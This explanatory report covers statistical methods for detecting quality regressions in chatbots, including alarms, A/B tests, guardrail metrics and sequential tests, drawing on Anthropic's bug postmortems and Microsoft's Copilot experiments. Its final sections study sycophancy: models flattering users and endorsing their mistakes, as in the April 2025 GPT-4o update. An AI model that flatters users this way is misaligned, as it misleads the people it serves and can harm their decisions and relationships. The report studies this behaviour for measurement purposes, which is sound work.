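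The correction is larger if some users rate much more often than others. If 99 users rate one answer each and another user rates 101, the average is two ratings per user, but just over half the ratings reflect one person's taste. A company can make this correction only if it can tell which ratings came from the same person.

### Before and after

The easiest way to look for a regression is to plot positivity by day and see whether it falls after an update. But a news story about the chatbot, a holiday, a wave of new users or a new feature that attracts harder tasks can also change positivity. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this, because these changes aren't due to chance.

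An A/B test solves most of the problem, because the users who keep the old version form a concurrent control group. Suppose that in the first week of the school holidays, positivity falls from 80% to 77% among users with the new version and from 80% to 78% in the control group. The update then accounts for one point of the decline and the holidays for two.

Users' expectations change too. In the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making major changes, and many people attributed the frustration to the initial excitement fading, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*. Anthropic received similar complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber* reports that Alex Albert, who worked in developer relations at Anthropic, replied that the company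 had found no widespread issues and had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it. He asked users to report specific problems with the thumbs-down button. A company could use a control group to distinguish fading excitement from a worse model, since excitement should fade equally in both groups.

A control group only helps detect faults that affect one group more than the other. If both versions run on the same broken servers, both get worse and the difference between them stays the same.

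### Alarms that add up small changes

Companies can't keep a control group for every part of their service, so they also need to track measures over time. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when a day's figure is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software maker SigmaXL, this rule gives one false alarm in about 370 observations. But if the complaint rate rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the rule takes about 44 days on average to detect the rise.

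A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, detects small lasting changes sooner by adding up the deviations. To watch for a rise in complaints, the company expresses each day's complaint rate as the number of standard deviations above normal, and updates a running total:

new total = old total + today's deviation − k

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold, h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift the company wants to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

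Suppose complaints are above normal by 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.6 standard deviations on six days in a row. With k at 0.5, the running total is 0.7, 0.6, 1.6, 2.0, 3.3 and 4.4. If h is 4, the alarm sounds on the sixth day, although no single day was more than 1.8 standard deviations above normal.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The table gives approximate averages for k = 0.5, assuming daily figures are independent and normally distributed.

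| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Days to detect a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 |

The same method works for falls in positivity. With 10,000 ratings a day, sampling noise gives a chatbot's daily positivity a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If nothing else varied, an alarm with h at 4 would detect the half-point fall from the earlier example in about six days. But weekends and news also affect ratings. If they raise the standard deviation to one point, detection takes about 27 days.

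False alarms also multiply when a company monitors many measures. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an automatic monitor that checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. It measured the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words instead of relying on user ratings. Over more than half a million hourly checks, a three-standard-deviation rule would have produced about 1,500 false alarms even if the measurements had followed a normal distribution. The researchers instead required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations and a minimum absolute size. This kind of monitor can detect that a model has changed, but not whether its answers have got worse.

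### Anthropic's bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains three bugs that degraded Claude's answers that year. The bugs overlapped in time but affected different models and requests.

| Fault | Main dates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | 5 August to 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong server setting caused errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 (both until 28 August) and Sonnet 4 |
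| A compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration | 25 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5 (until 4 September), and probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests among its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the fault had lowered positivity by ten points among the affected answers, about 3.9 million ratings per group would have been needed to detect it in the total at the initial share, but only about 10,100 at the peak. The ten-point drop is hypothetical, but the calculation is consistent with the jump in negative reports on 29 August. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the reports to the change, because the change seemed routine and the company had no clear way to link online reports to recent changes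 in its systems.

The fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected also varied by how customers reached Claude, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

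Together, the bugs produced contradictory reports that at first looked like normal variation. It was reasonable to doubt these reports, given the earlier waves of complaints. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) called the Opus fault notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

Standard monitoring was little help, because it checks for crashes, error codes and unresponsive servers. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that run language models, calls a failure "silent" if the server reports success but the answer is bad. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

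Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so a written report could give engineers an example they would not otherwise have seen. In its incident log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

Specific reports are also less affected by noise. If a company normally receives 1,000 general complaints a day, the count will typically vary by about 32 by chance, so ten extra complaints will go unnoticed. Ten reports of Thai characters in English answers would stand out because the normal number is close to zero. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The compiler bug was harder to diagnose even with an example, because the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

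Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, faster tools for investigating user feedback, and continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve users. Running evaluations on those systems would expose the tests to routing errors, but rare errors would still be hard to detect. When the first bug affected 0.8% of requests, a set of 100 test questions would on average have included less than one misrouted request, compared with 16 at the peak.

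Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one piece of code on its own. This criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a test of the code that selects the next word could have caught the bug however few users it affected, if the test reproduced the conditions that triggered it.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Three changes hurt Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic each one affected, but they would have been hard to detect for different reasons. The lower default reasoning effort affected most users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, since few changed the default, but made the model only slightly less capable in Anthropic's tests. The bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning did more damage, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The prompt instruction about answer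 length also affected Opus 4.7.

The timing of the faults would have made a before-and-after chart hard to read. The first two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. Anthropic added the prompt line the day it released Opus 4.7, so any change in overall ratings that day could have come from either. Ratings of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which also received the line, would have been a better guide to the line's effect, though some of their users were probably switching to the new model.

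One bug also produced two kinds of complaints. It deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning, which made the assistant forgetful and stopped the program from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes the lost reuse is why other users reported reaching their usage limits too quickly. A company that counts the two kinds of complaints separately could see two small increases and not investigate either.

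Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic. One changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Some users supplied much more evidence than a normal complaint. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the assistant reads files, edits them or runs commands. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away. Negative prompts in Laurenzo's logs rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. By the formula above, about 700 independent prompts from each period would be enough to detect that rise. Chance is therefore an unlikely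 explanation, but the comparison had no control group, and prompts from the same people are not independent.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which it waits for problems to appear before going further.

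A gradual rollout can provide a concurrent control group if the company chooses at random who gets the change first, but it slows detection because few people have the new version. If a chatbot receives 10,000 ratings a day and 5% of its users have the update, only 500 of those ratings concern the new version. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% would require about 13,700 ratings of the new version, which would take 27 days to collect. A test with equal groups would require more ratings of the new version, because its smaller control group would add more noise.

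## Controlled experiments and guardrail metrics for model updates

A company that lets users choose when to switch to a new version learns little by comparing users who switched with those who didn't. Early switchers are probably keener users with harder tasks, so their ratings would differ even if the versions were identical. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. People who saw error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users ran into more crashes and were also more likely to stay.

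Random assignment avoids this problem because it does not depend on how keen, patient or skilled a user is. In large groups these traits even out, including traits that nobody has thought to measure. If both groups use the chatbot over the same period and the experiment works as planned, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the update.

Companies need controlled experiments because they are bad at predicting which changes will help. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve.

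### Running an experiment step by step

The company first chooses the unit of assignment. Assigning each message separately would mix two models in one conversation, so most experiments assign users. This gives each person a consistent product and lets the company compare return visits. If people don't log in, the company may be assigning browsers instead, and the same person can get the old version on a phone and the new one on a laptop.

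Kohavi and Longbotham recommend starting an experiment with a small percentage of traffic to catch serious faults, then ramping up to equal groups, which give the most precise comparison for a given number of users. Meta typically gives each version of its chatbot models 10% of traffic and measures the results over a week, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026).

The company has to be careful with data collected while it gradually releases a new version. If it gives the new version to 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday, and ratings are always lower at weekends, combining the two days' data would make the new version look worse than the old one even if users rated both equally on each day.

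| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 80% positive (9,900 ratings) | 81% positive (100 ratings) |
| Saturday | 70% positive (5,000 ratings) | 71% positive (5,000 ratings) |
| Both days combined | 76.6% positive | 71.2% positive |

The new version did better on both days but looks five points worse overall, because nearly all its ratings come from Saturday. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The company can avoid it by keeping the shares fixed during the period it analyses.

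Responses to a small test group can also be slower for reasons unrelated to the update. Systems often store recent work for reuse, and a version with few users has less of it stored.

Experiments should last at least a week, and preferably several, to cover both weekdays and weekends. The company should write down a stopping rule beforehand, such as running for 14 days unless a named measure shows clear harm. Otherwise it may be tempted to stop on whichever day the results look best.

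Finally, the company decides whose data to analyse. A change to how a chatbot reads spreadsheets can't affect people who never upload one, and including them only adds noise, so the company can compare only the people in each group who uploaded one. This is harder if the new version automatically does something new, such as searching the web, because the company then has to record which control-group conversations would have triggered a search.

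### Success metrics and guardrails

An update can achieve its goal and still do harm elsewhere. Microsoft's search engine Bing tested advertisements with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and user engagement got worse, so the design would have seemed successful if Bing hadn't measured engagement. Bing then made room for the links by showing fewer advertisements per search. This left users no worse off and still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year.

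*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify sorts its metrics into four types. The last column shows how a company might apply them to an update that makes a chatbot faster.

| Type | Condition for release | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Success metric | At least one improves significantly | Time until the answer appears |
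| Guardrail metric | The data rule out a loss larger than a set margin, for every guardrail | Positivity rate |
| Deterioration metric | None gets significantly worse | Share of users who experience a crash |
| Quality metric | No check finds a fault in the experiment | Sizes of the two groups |

Spotify also checks every success and guardrail metric for deterioration, so it would notice if a measure it hoped to raise fell instead.

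Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), the standard textbook on these experiments, uses "guardrail" more broadly. Its chapter *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* distinguishes organisational guardrails, which protect the business, from trust-related guardrails, which show when the experiment itself may be invalid.

### Checking the experiment itself

The main trust-related guardrail is a check for sample ratio mismatch, where group sizes differ from the plan by more than chance would explain. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists faulty assignment, lost telemetry and data processing errors among the causes. The check matters because the missing users may differ from the rest.

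Suppose a company assigns 50,000 users each to the old and new versions of a chatbot, and 80% complete a task on the old version but 79% on the new one. The new version crashes for 1,400 users before the app can send any telemetry, so they are missing from the data. The company records 39,500 successes among 48,600 users, or 81.3%, and the new version appears to be 1.3 points better when it is one point worse.

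The group sizes reveal the problem, because a gap as large as 50,000 to 48,600 would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 experiments if assignment and recording had worked. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend hiding the results whenever the probability of such a gap is below one in 1,000, because people who have seen a pleasing result tend to explain away its flaws.

Companies can also run an A/A test, which gives both groups the same version. At the 5% significance level, about one such test in 20 should show a significant difference by chance. A much higher rate suggests that the assignment or the statistics are faulty.

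Neither check detects interference between the groups. If a new model writes longer answers and runs on the same machines as the old one, it may slow the service for everybody, so the difference between the groups understates the harm.

### "No significant fall" does not mean "no fall"

People most often misread a guardrail metric by concluding that an update did no harm because the measured decline was not statistically significant. A small experiment can miss even a large decline, so a company using this rule could approve almost any update by testing it on few enough people.

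In a non-inferiority test, the company decides beforehand on a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and releases the update only if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. The method is common in medicine, where a new drug may be worth using even if it is slightly less effective. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) gives fewer side effects as one possible reason. For a chatbot, the reason could be speed or lower cost.

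Suppose a company would accept a loss of up to 2 points in positivity for a faster model. It collects 5,000 ratings of each version, all from different users, and finds 80% positive for the old model and 79% for the new one. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 5,000 + 0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 5,000) = 0.81 points

The 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −2.6 to +0.6 points. It includes zero, so the fall is not significant and the update passes the naive test. But it also includes losses of more than 2 points, so the update fails the non-inferiority test. The table compares this result with two others.

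| Ratings per version | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Significant fall? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 | No | No |
| 20,000 | −1.0 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.5 | No | Yes |

In the second row, the new model is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the company had decided to accept. Spotify's rule would still block this update because it also requires that no guardrail metric get significantly worse.

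The margin needs a practical justification, because a drop in positivity means little by itself. A company can decide how many extra bad answers it would tolerate and calculate the margin from that. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10% bad answers and 64% positivity, a 2-point fall in positivity corresponds to bad answers rising to 10.8%, if rating habits stay the same.

Even a sensible margin can allow a slow decline. If five updates in a row each lower positivity by one point, each can pass with a 2-point margin, but positivity ends up five points lower. Comparing the newest version with a much older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

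Using several guardrails makes it harder to approve a good update. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing when the update has changed nothing, all ten pass only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by giving each test more power. For one success metric and ten guardrails, each test needs 98.2% power instead of 80%. In the positivity example, that raises the number of ratings needed per version from about 6,300 to about 13,100.

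The significance level for success metrics must be corrected for the number of metrics, because any one of them can justify a release and each extra metric adds another chance of a false positive. Guardrails don't need this correction, because an update must pass every guardrail, so adding more never makes it easier for a bad update to get through.

### How Microsoft tested new models for GitHub Copilot

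GitHub Copilot suggests edits as programmers type. Programmers can accept, dismiss or ignore each suggestion, which gives Microsoft implicit signals much like those from chatbot users. Copilot used three separate models to complete code at the cursor, edit nearby lines and edit distant ones. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, explains how the teams replaced all three with a single model in two steps. They mainly wanted to keep the quality of the suggestions while making the system faster and simpler, so guardrail metrics were central to the decision.

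Each experiment divided a new random sample of VS Code users equally between the versions. Most experiments lasted at least 7 days, some 14, and the shortest 5. None had a sample ratio mismatch. The teams chose the target measures beforehand. They tested 24 candidate models in all and stopped four of these tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions.

The table shows percentage changes with 95% confidence intervals for the models that Microsoft chose. The first column compares the model from step one, which merged the two editing models, with the original system. The second compares the final model alone with the system from step one, and the third compares the final model plus changes to the editor software with that same system. An asterisk marks changes significant at the 5% level.

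| Measure per user | Step one | Step two, model only | Step two, with software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | −2.6 ± 9.4 | +2.9 ± 7.5 | +4.4 ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +16.0 ± 19.1 | +12.2 ± 12.2* | −10.1 ± 9.9* |
| Ignored suggestions | +3.4 ± 8.5 | +9.3 ± 6.9* | +5.6 ± 6.1 |
| Accepted characters still present after 5 minutes | +1.3 ± 9.6 | −11.6 ± 7.8* | −2.4 ± 6.0 |
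| Share who accept suggestions on two or more days | −2.5 ± 4.3 | +2.0 ± 4.0 | +2.9 ± 2.5* |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −6.8 ± 2.0* | −10.8 ± 1.6* | −11.0 ± 1.1* |

In step one, no quality measure got significantly worse, suggestions appeared sooner, and the model wrote 59% less text per response. But the interval for dismissals runs from a 3% fall to a 35% rise, and accepted suggestions may have fallen by as much as 12%. With a margin of 10%, this model would have failed the non-inferiority test on both measures.

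The teams write that a lack of significance doesn't establish that two models are equivalent. They say they also consider the direction and width of each interval, and delay a release if the results are too uncertain to rule out regressions. By that standard, the result for dismissals looks like a reason to wait, but they released the model. But they kept a 200-millisecond delay before some suggestions appear, after finding that removing it made suggestions appear 9% sooner and changed dismissals by +14% ± 26%. The much larger savings in step one may justify the different treatment, but the paper gives no margin that readers could use to check either decision.

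Staff testing also led the teams to hold back two candidates that met all the quantitative criteria in the second round of step one. Testers found that the models made too many suggestions, duplicated code and inserted code in the wrong place. For example, a model might add the right new field to a form but put it a line too early. The teams built a set of 19 test cases from such failures to screen later models.

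Step two produced mixed results. The teams first used the step-one model for all three tasks without more training, and accepted suggestions fell by 22%. After retraining, acceptances recovered and suggestions appeared faster than before, but users dismissed more suggestions and kept less of the code they accepted. The teams then ran a separate test in which they kept the model fixed and changed the editor so that ignored suggestions no longer reappeared in another form. This cut dismissals by 22% but made suggestions appear 4% later. Dismissals therefore depend heavily on the software around the model, and a company that blamed them all on the model could retrain it needlessly.

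Even the final fall in dismissals is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams looked at 12 measures per experiment without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the measures were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant. After a Bonferroni correction, the gains in speed remain significant, but the fall in dismissals and the rise in repeat use do not. The paper also warns that the reported effects may be too large, because the teams used the same experiments to choose the models and to measure them. The winner among 24 candidates probably did well partly by chance. A second experiment on new users would give a fairer estimate.

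### What is different about chatbots

Users' reactions to a new model can change as they adapt to its style. Someone used to adding "be brief" to every request may find a naturally brief model too terse until they drop the habit. Other users may enjoy a new personality for a week and then tire of it. Kohavi and Longbotham call these primacy and novelty effects, and advise running the experiment until the measured difference stabilizes. A company can plot the difference between the groups each week, but it should keep counting everyone it originally assigned. If it counts only people who are still active, the new version will look better as those who dislike it leave.

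Memory makes it harder to isolate each version's effects. A user who switches between models in either direction may bring notes that the previous model saved, and existing conversations contain that model's answers. The company can limit part of its analysis to conversations that began after users were assigned a version, but saved memories still affect those. OpenAI found that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If such an effect builds up as the new model saves more notes, a one-week test will underestimate it.

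Changes that pass separate tests can do harm together. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. But a company can test the finished bundle against the current version, then remove one change at a time to see what each contributes.

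Microsoft tested three software changes for Copilot by removing them one at a time. Removing the gradual display of suggestions cut acceptances by 10%, while removing a new way of displaying edits had no significant effect. This method can miss a fault that two changes each cause independently, because the fault remains when only one of them is removed.

Speed and cost can also improve while answers get worse, and experiments measure the improvement more precisely than the harm. In Copilot's step one, the margin of error was 2 points for the time until a suggestion appeared and 19 points for dismissals. A company that acts only on statistically significant results will therefore tend to favour fast, cheap models, even if it cares equally about quality. LeadDev reports that Anthropic later acknowledged that it was a mistake to trade reasoning effort for speed in Claude Code. A non-inferiority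 test on quality helps correct this imbalance, because uncertainty then counts against the new version.

### Looking at the results early

During an experiment, the company has good reason to keep checking for harm. But an ordinary significance test limits false positives to 5% only if the company runs it once. Each extra check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that someone who keeps testing until a result is significant is certain to get one eventually, even if there is no real difference.

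A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The version that Johari and colleagues use calculates a ratio after each new observation:

ratio = probability of the data averaged over many possible effects ÷ probability of the data if there is no effect

The test declares a difference when the ratio reaches 20. The ratio starts at 1 and, if the two versions are the same, doesn't rise on average, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The false-positive rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the company checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated experiments with no real effect, checking the results after every 10 people, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a sequential method kept the rate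 below 5%.

A sequential test needs more data to detect a small effect if the experiment runs to its planned end, but it can detect a large regression within hours or days, before it reaches most users. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) developed such tests for Netflix, which tries new software on a small share of traffic first. Engineers there had been repeatedly running tests designed to be run once. Because a sequential test could run forever if nothing was wrong, Lindon and colleagues added a rule that ends it once the data rule out any difference large enough to matter.

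The Netflix tests also compare more than averages. The average wait before a film starts can stay the same while a few viewers wait much longer, and those viewers may already have slow connections. A chatbot update could leave the average response time unchanged but make the chatbot almost unusable for some long requests.

Companies can use sequential tests for only some of their checks. In simulations of Spotify's rule, Schultzberg and colleagues checked for deterioration and faulty experiments ten times during the test but judged success and guardrail metrics only at the end. This suits chatbots well because a company should quickly stop an update that does serious harm, but an early improvement may be a novelty effect.

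### What random assignment cannot fix

Random assignment ensures that other differences between users don't explain the result, but the measure can still be misleading. With Copilot, longer suggestions can raise the number of characters that users keep, even if users delete the same fraction as before. A larger experiment would estimate that increase more precisely but wouldn't show whether the suggestions were better.

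The same applies to thumbs ratings. In the earlier example, positivity rose although the answers got worse, because disappointed users rated less often. If they had rated less often because of a redesigned button that both groups saw, an A/B test would remove the distortion. But if the update itself made them less likely to complain, perhaps because its wrong answers were more polite, only the new version's group would show the distortion. The experiment would correctly show that the update raised positivity, and the update would pass any non-inferiority test on that measure. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering April 2025 update likewise indicated that users liked it.

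## Why agreeable answers are rated well, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A thumbs up means that a user approved of an answer when they read it, which is different from the answer being correct and serving the user's interests. The two usually go together, because people dislike answers that are obviously wrong or useless. But users can approve of a bad answer when they can't see what is wrong with it, or when the fault is itself pleasant.

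People often ask a chatbot about a rash, a contract or a quarrel because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily check the reply. They can judge whether it is clear and confident, but a wrong reply can be both. Most people also enjoy hearing that they were right. They usually rate an answer, if at all, soon after reading it and before acting on it. If the advice later turns out badly, they are unlikely to go back and change the rating.

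A hypothetical example shows how these habits can affect a chatbot's positivity rate. Suppose users are mistaken about something in 10% of their questions. Of the answers they rate, they give a thumbs up to 85% of those that agree with them, whether or not the users are right, and to 60% of those that correct them. The old model corrects 90% of users' mistakes, and an update lowers this to 50%.

| | Positivity when the user is mistaken | Overall positivity | Answers that endorse a mistake |
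|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62.5% | 82.75% | 1% |
| New model | 72.5% | 83.75% | 5% |

In the example, positivity rises by one point while five times as many answers endorse a mistake. How well this describes real users depends on how much they prefer agreement to correction. Several groups of researchers have measured that preference.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum, but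 wasn't told the forum's verdict.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and others talked to a model that did not. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic model's users scored on seven-point scales.

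| | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. In the live chats, participants rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality, but were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship after using it. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, those who had received the less flattering replies apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters, compared with 50% for those who had received the sycophantic replies.

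Asking users directly whether a chatbot is honest might not expose sycophancy, because participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The first experiment also compared warm, human-like replies with machine-like ones. The style made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so friendly wording doesn't explain the results.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether people were rewarding praise or punishing criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, but didn't track whether they made up with the other person. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, according to the paper's first version, from 2025.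 No outsider had judged who was at fault, so some of these participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal topic with three unlabelled chatbots and then choose which to keep talking to. One chatbot was sycophantic, one challenged the user, and one was neutral, presenting several perspectives without taking sides. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

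In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. So users who give a thumbs up may be accurately reporting that a conversation comforted them, but the company can't tell from the rating whether it is for the comfort or the advice.

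### How much flattery people prefer

Researchers had evidence of a preference for agreement well before these experiments. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with a logistic regression:

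probability of preferring A to B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs left out of its training data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses. In another test, people usually, but not always, preferred a response that corrected a user's false belief over a well-written one that confirmed it.

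Agreement is often the right response, however, so preferring it doesn't necessarily mean preferring flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On a test set of 299 responses, the model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time.

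The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was. The last column covers only mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, such as a user's wrong belief that they treated a friend fairly.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
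| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which suggests that people don't always reward flattery. But people on Chatbot Arena showed the strongest preference for agreement when the user was morally in the wrong, and they most resemble ordinary chatbot users because they judge answers to their own questions. The exact size of that preference is uncertain because it comes from one of many subgroups, and the researchers reported any subgroup with more than 100 comparisons, which could leave a margin of error above ten points.

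Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personalities. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline version no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In another study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

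| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users were least satisfied with the objective version, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. An update from the baseline model to the strongly sycophantic one might therefore leave ratings roughly flat even though the model lost its resistance to pressure. An ordinary knowledge test wouldn't reveal the change either. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on MMLU-Pro, where no user argues back.

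With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate differences in ratings. The accuracy figures and the ratings also come from different tasks, and the versions differed in tone as well as agreement. The results therefore don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, or that they disliked being corrected rather than the objective version's tone.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that people's appetite for flattery has limits. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to divide money between savings and shares. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others they talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. The instructions raised the share of arguments favouring the user's initial view from 62% to 77%.

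Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points, and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.03. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be about as flattering as users want. The setting may also have contributed. Many of the tasks paid participants based on their decisions, which gave them a reason to want good advice, whereas someone complaining about a partner has less reason to welcome the opposing argument.

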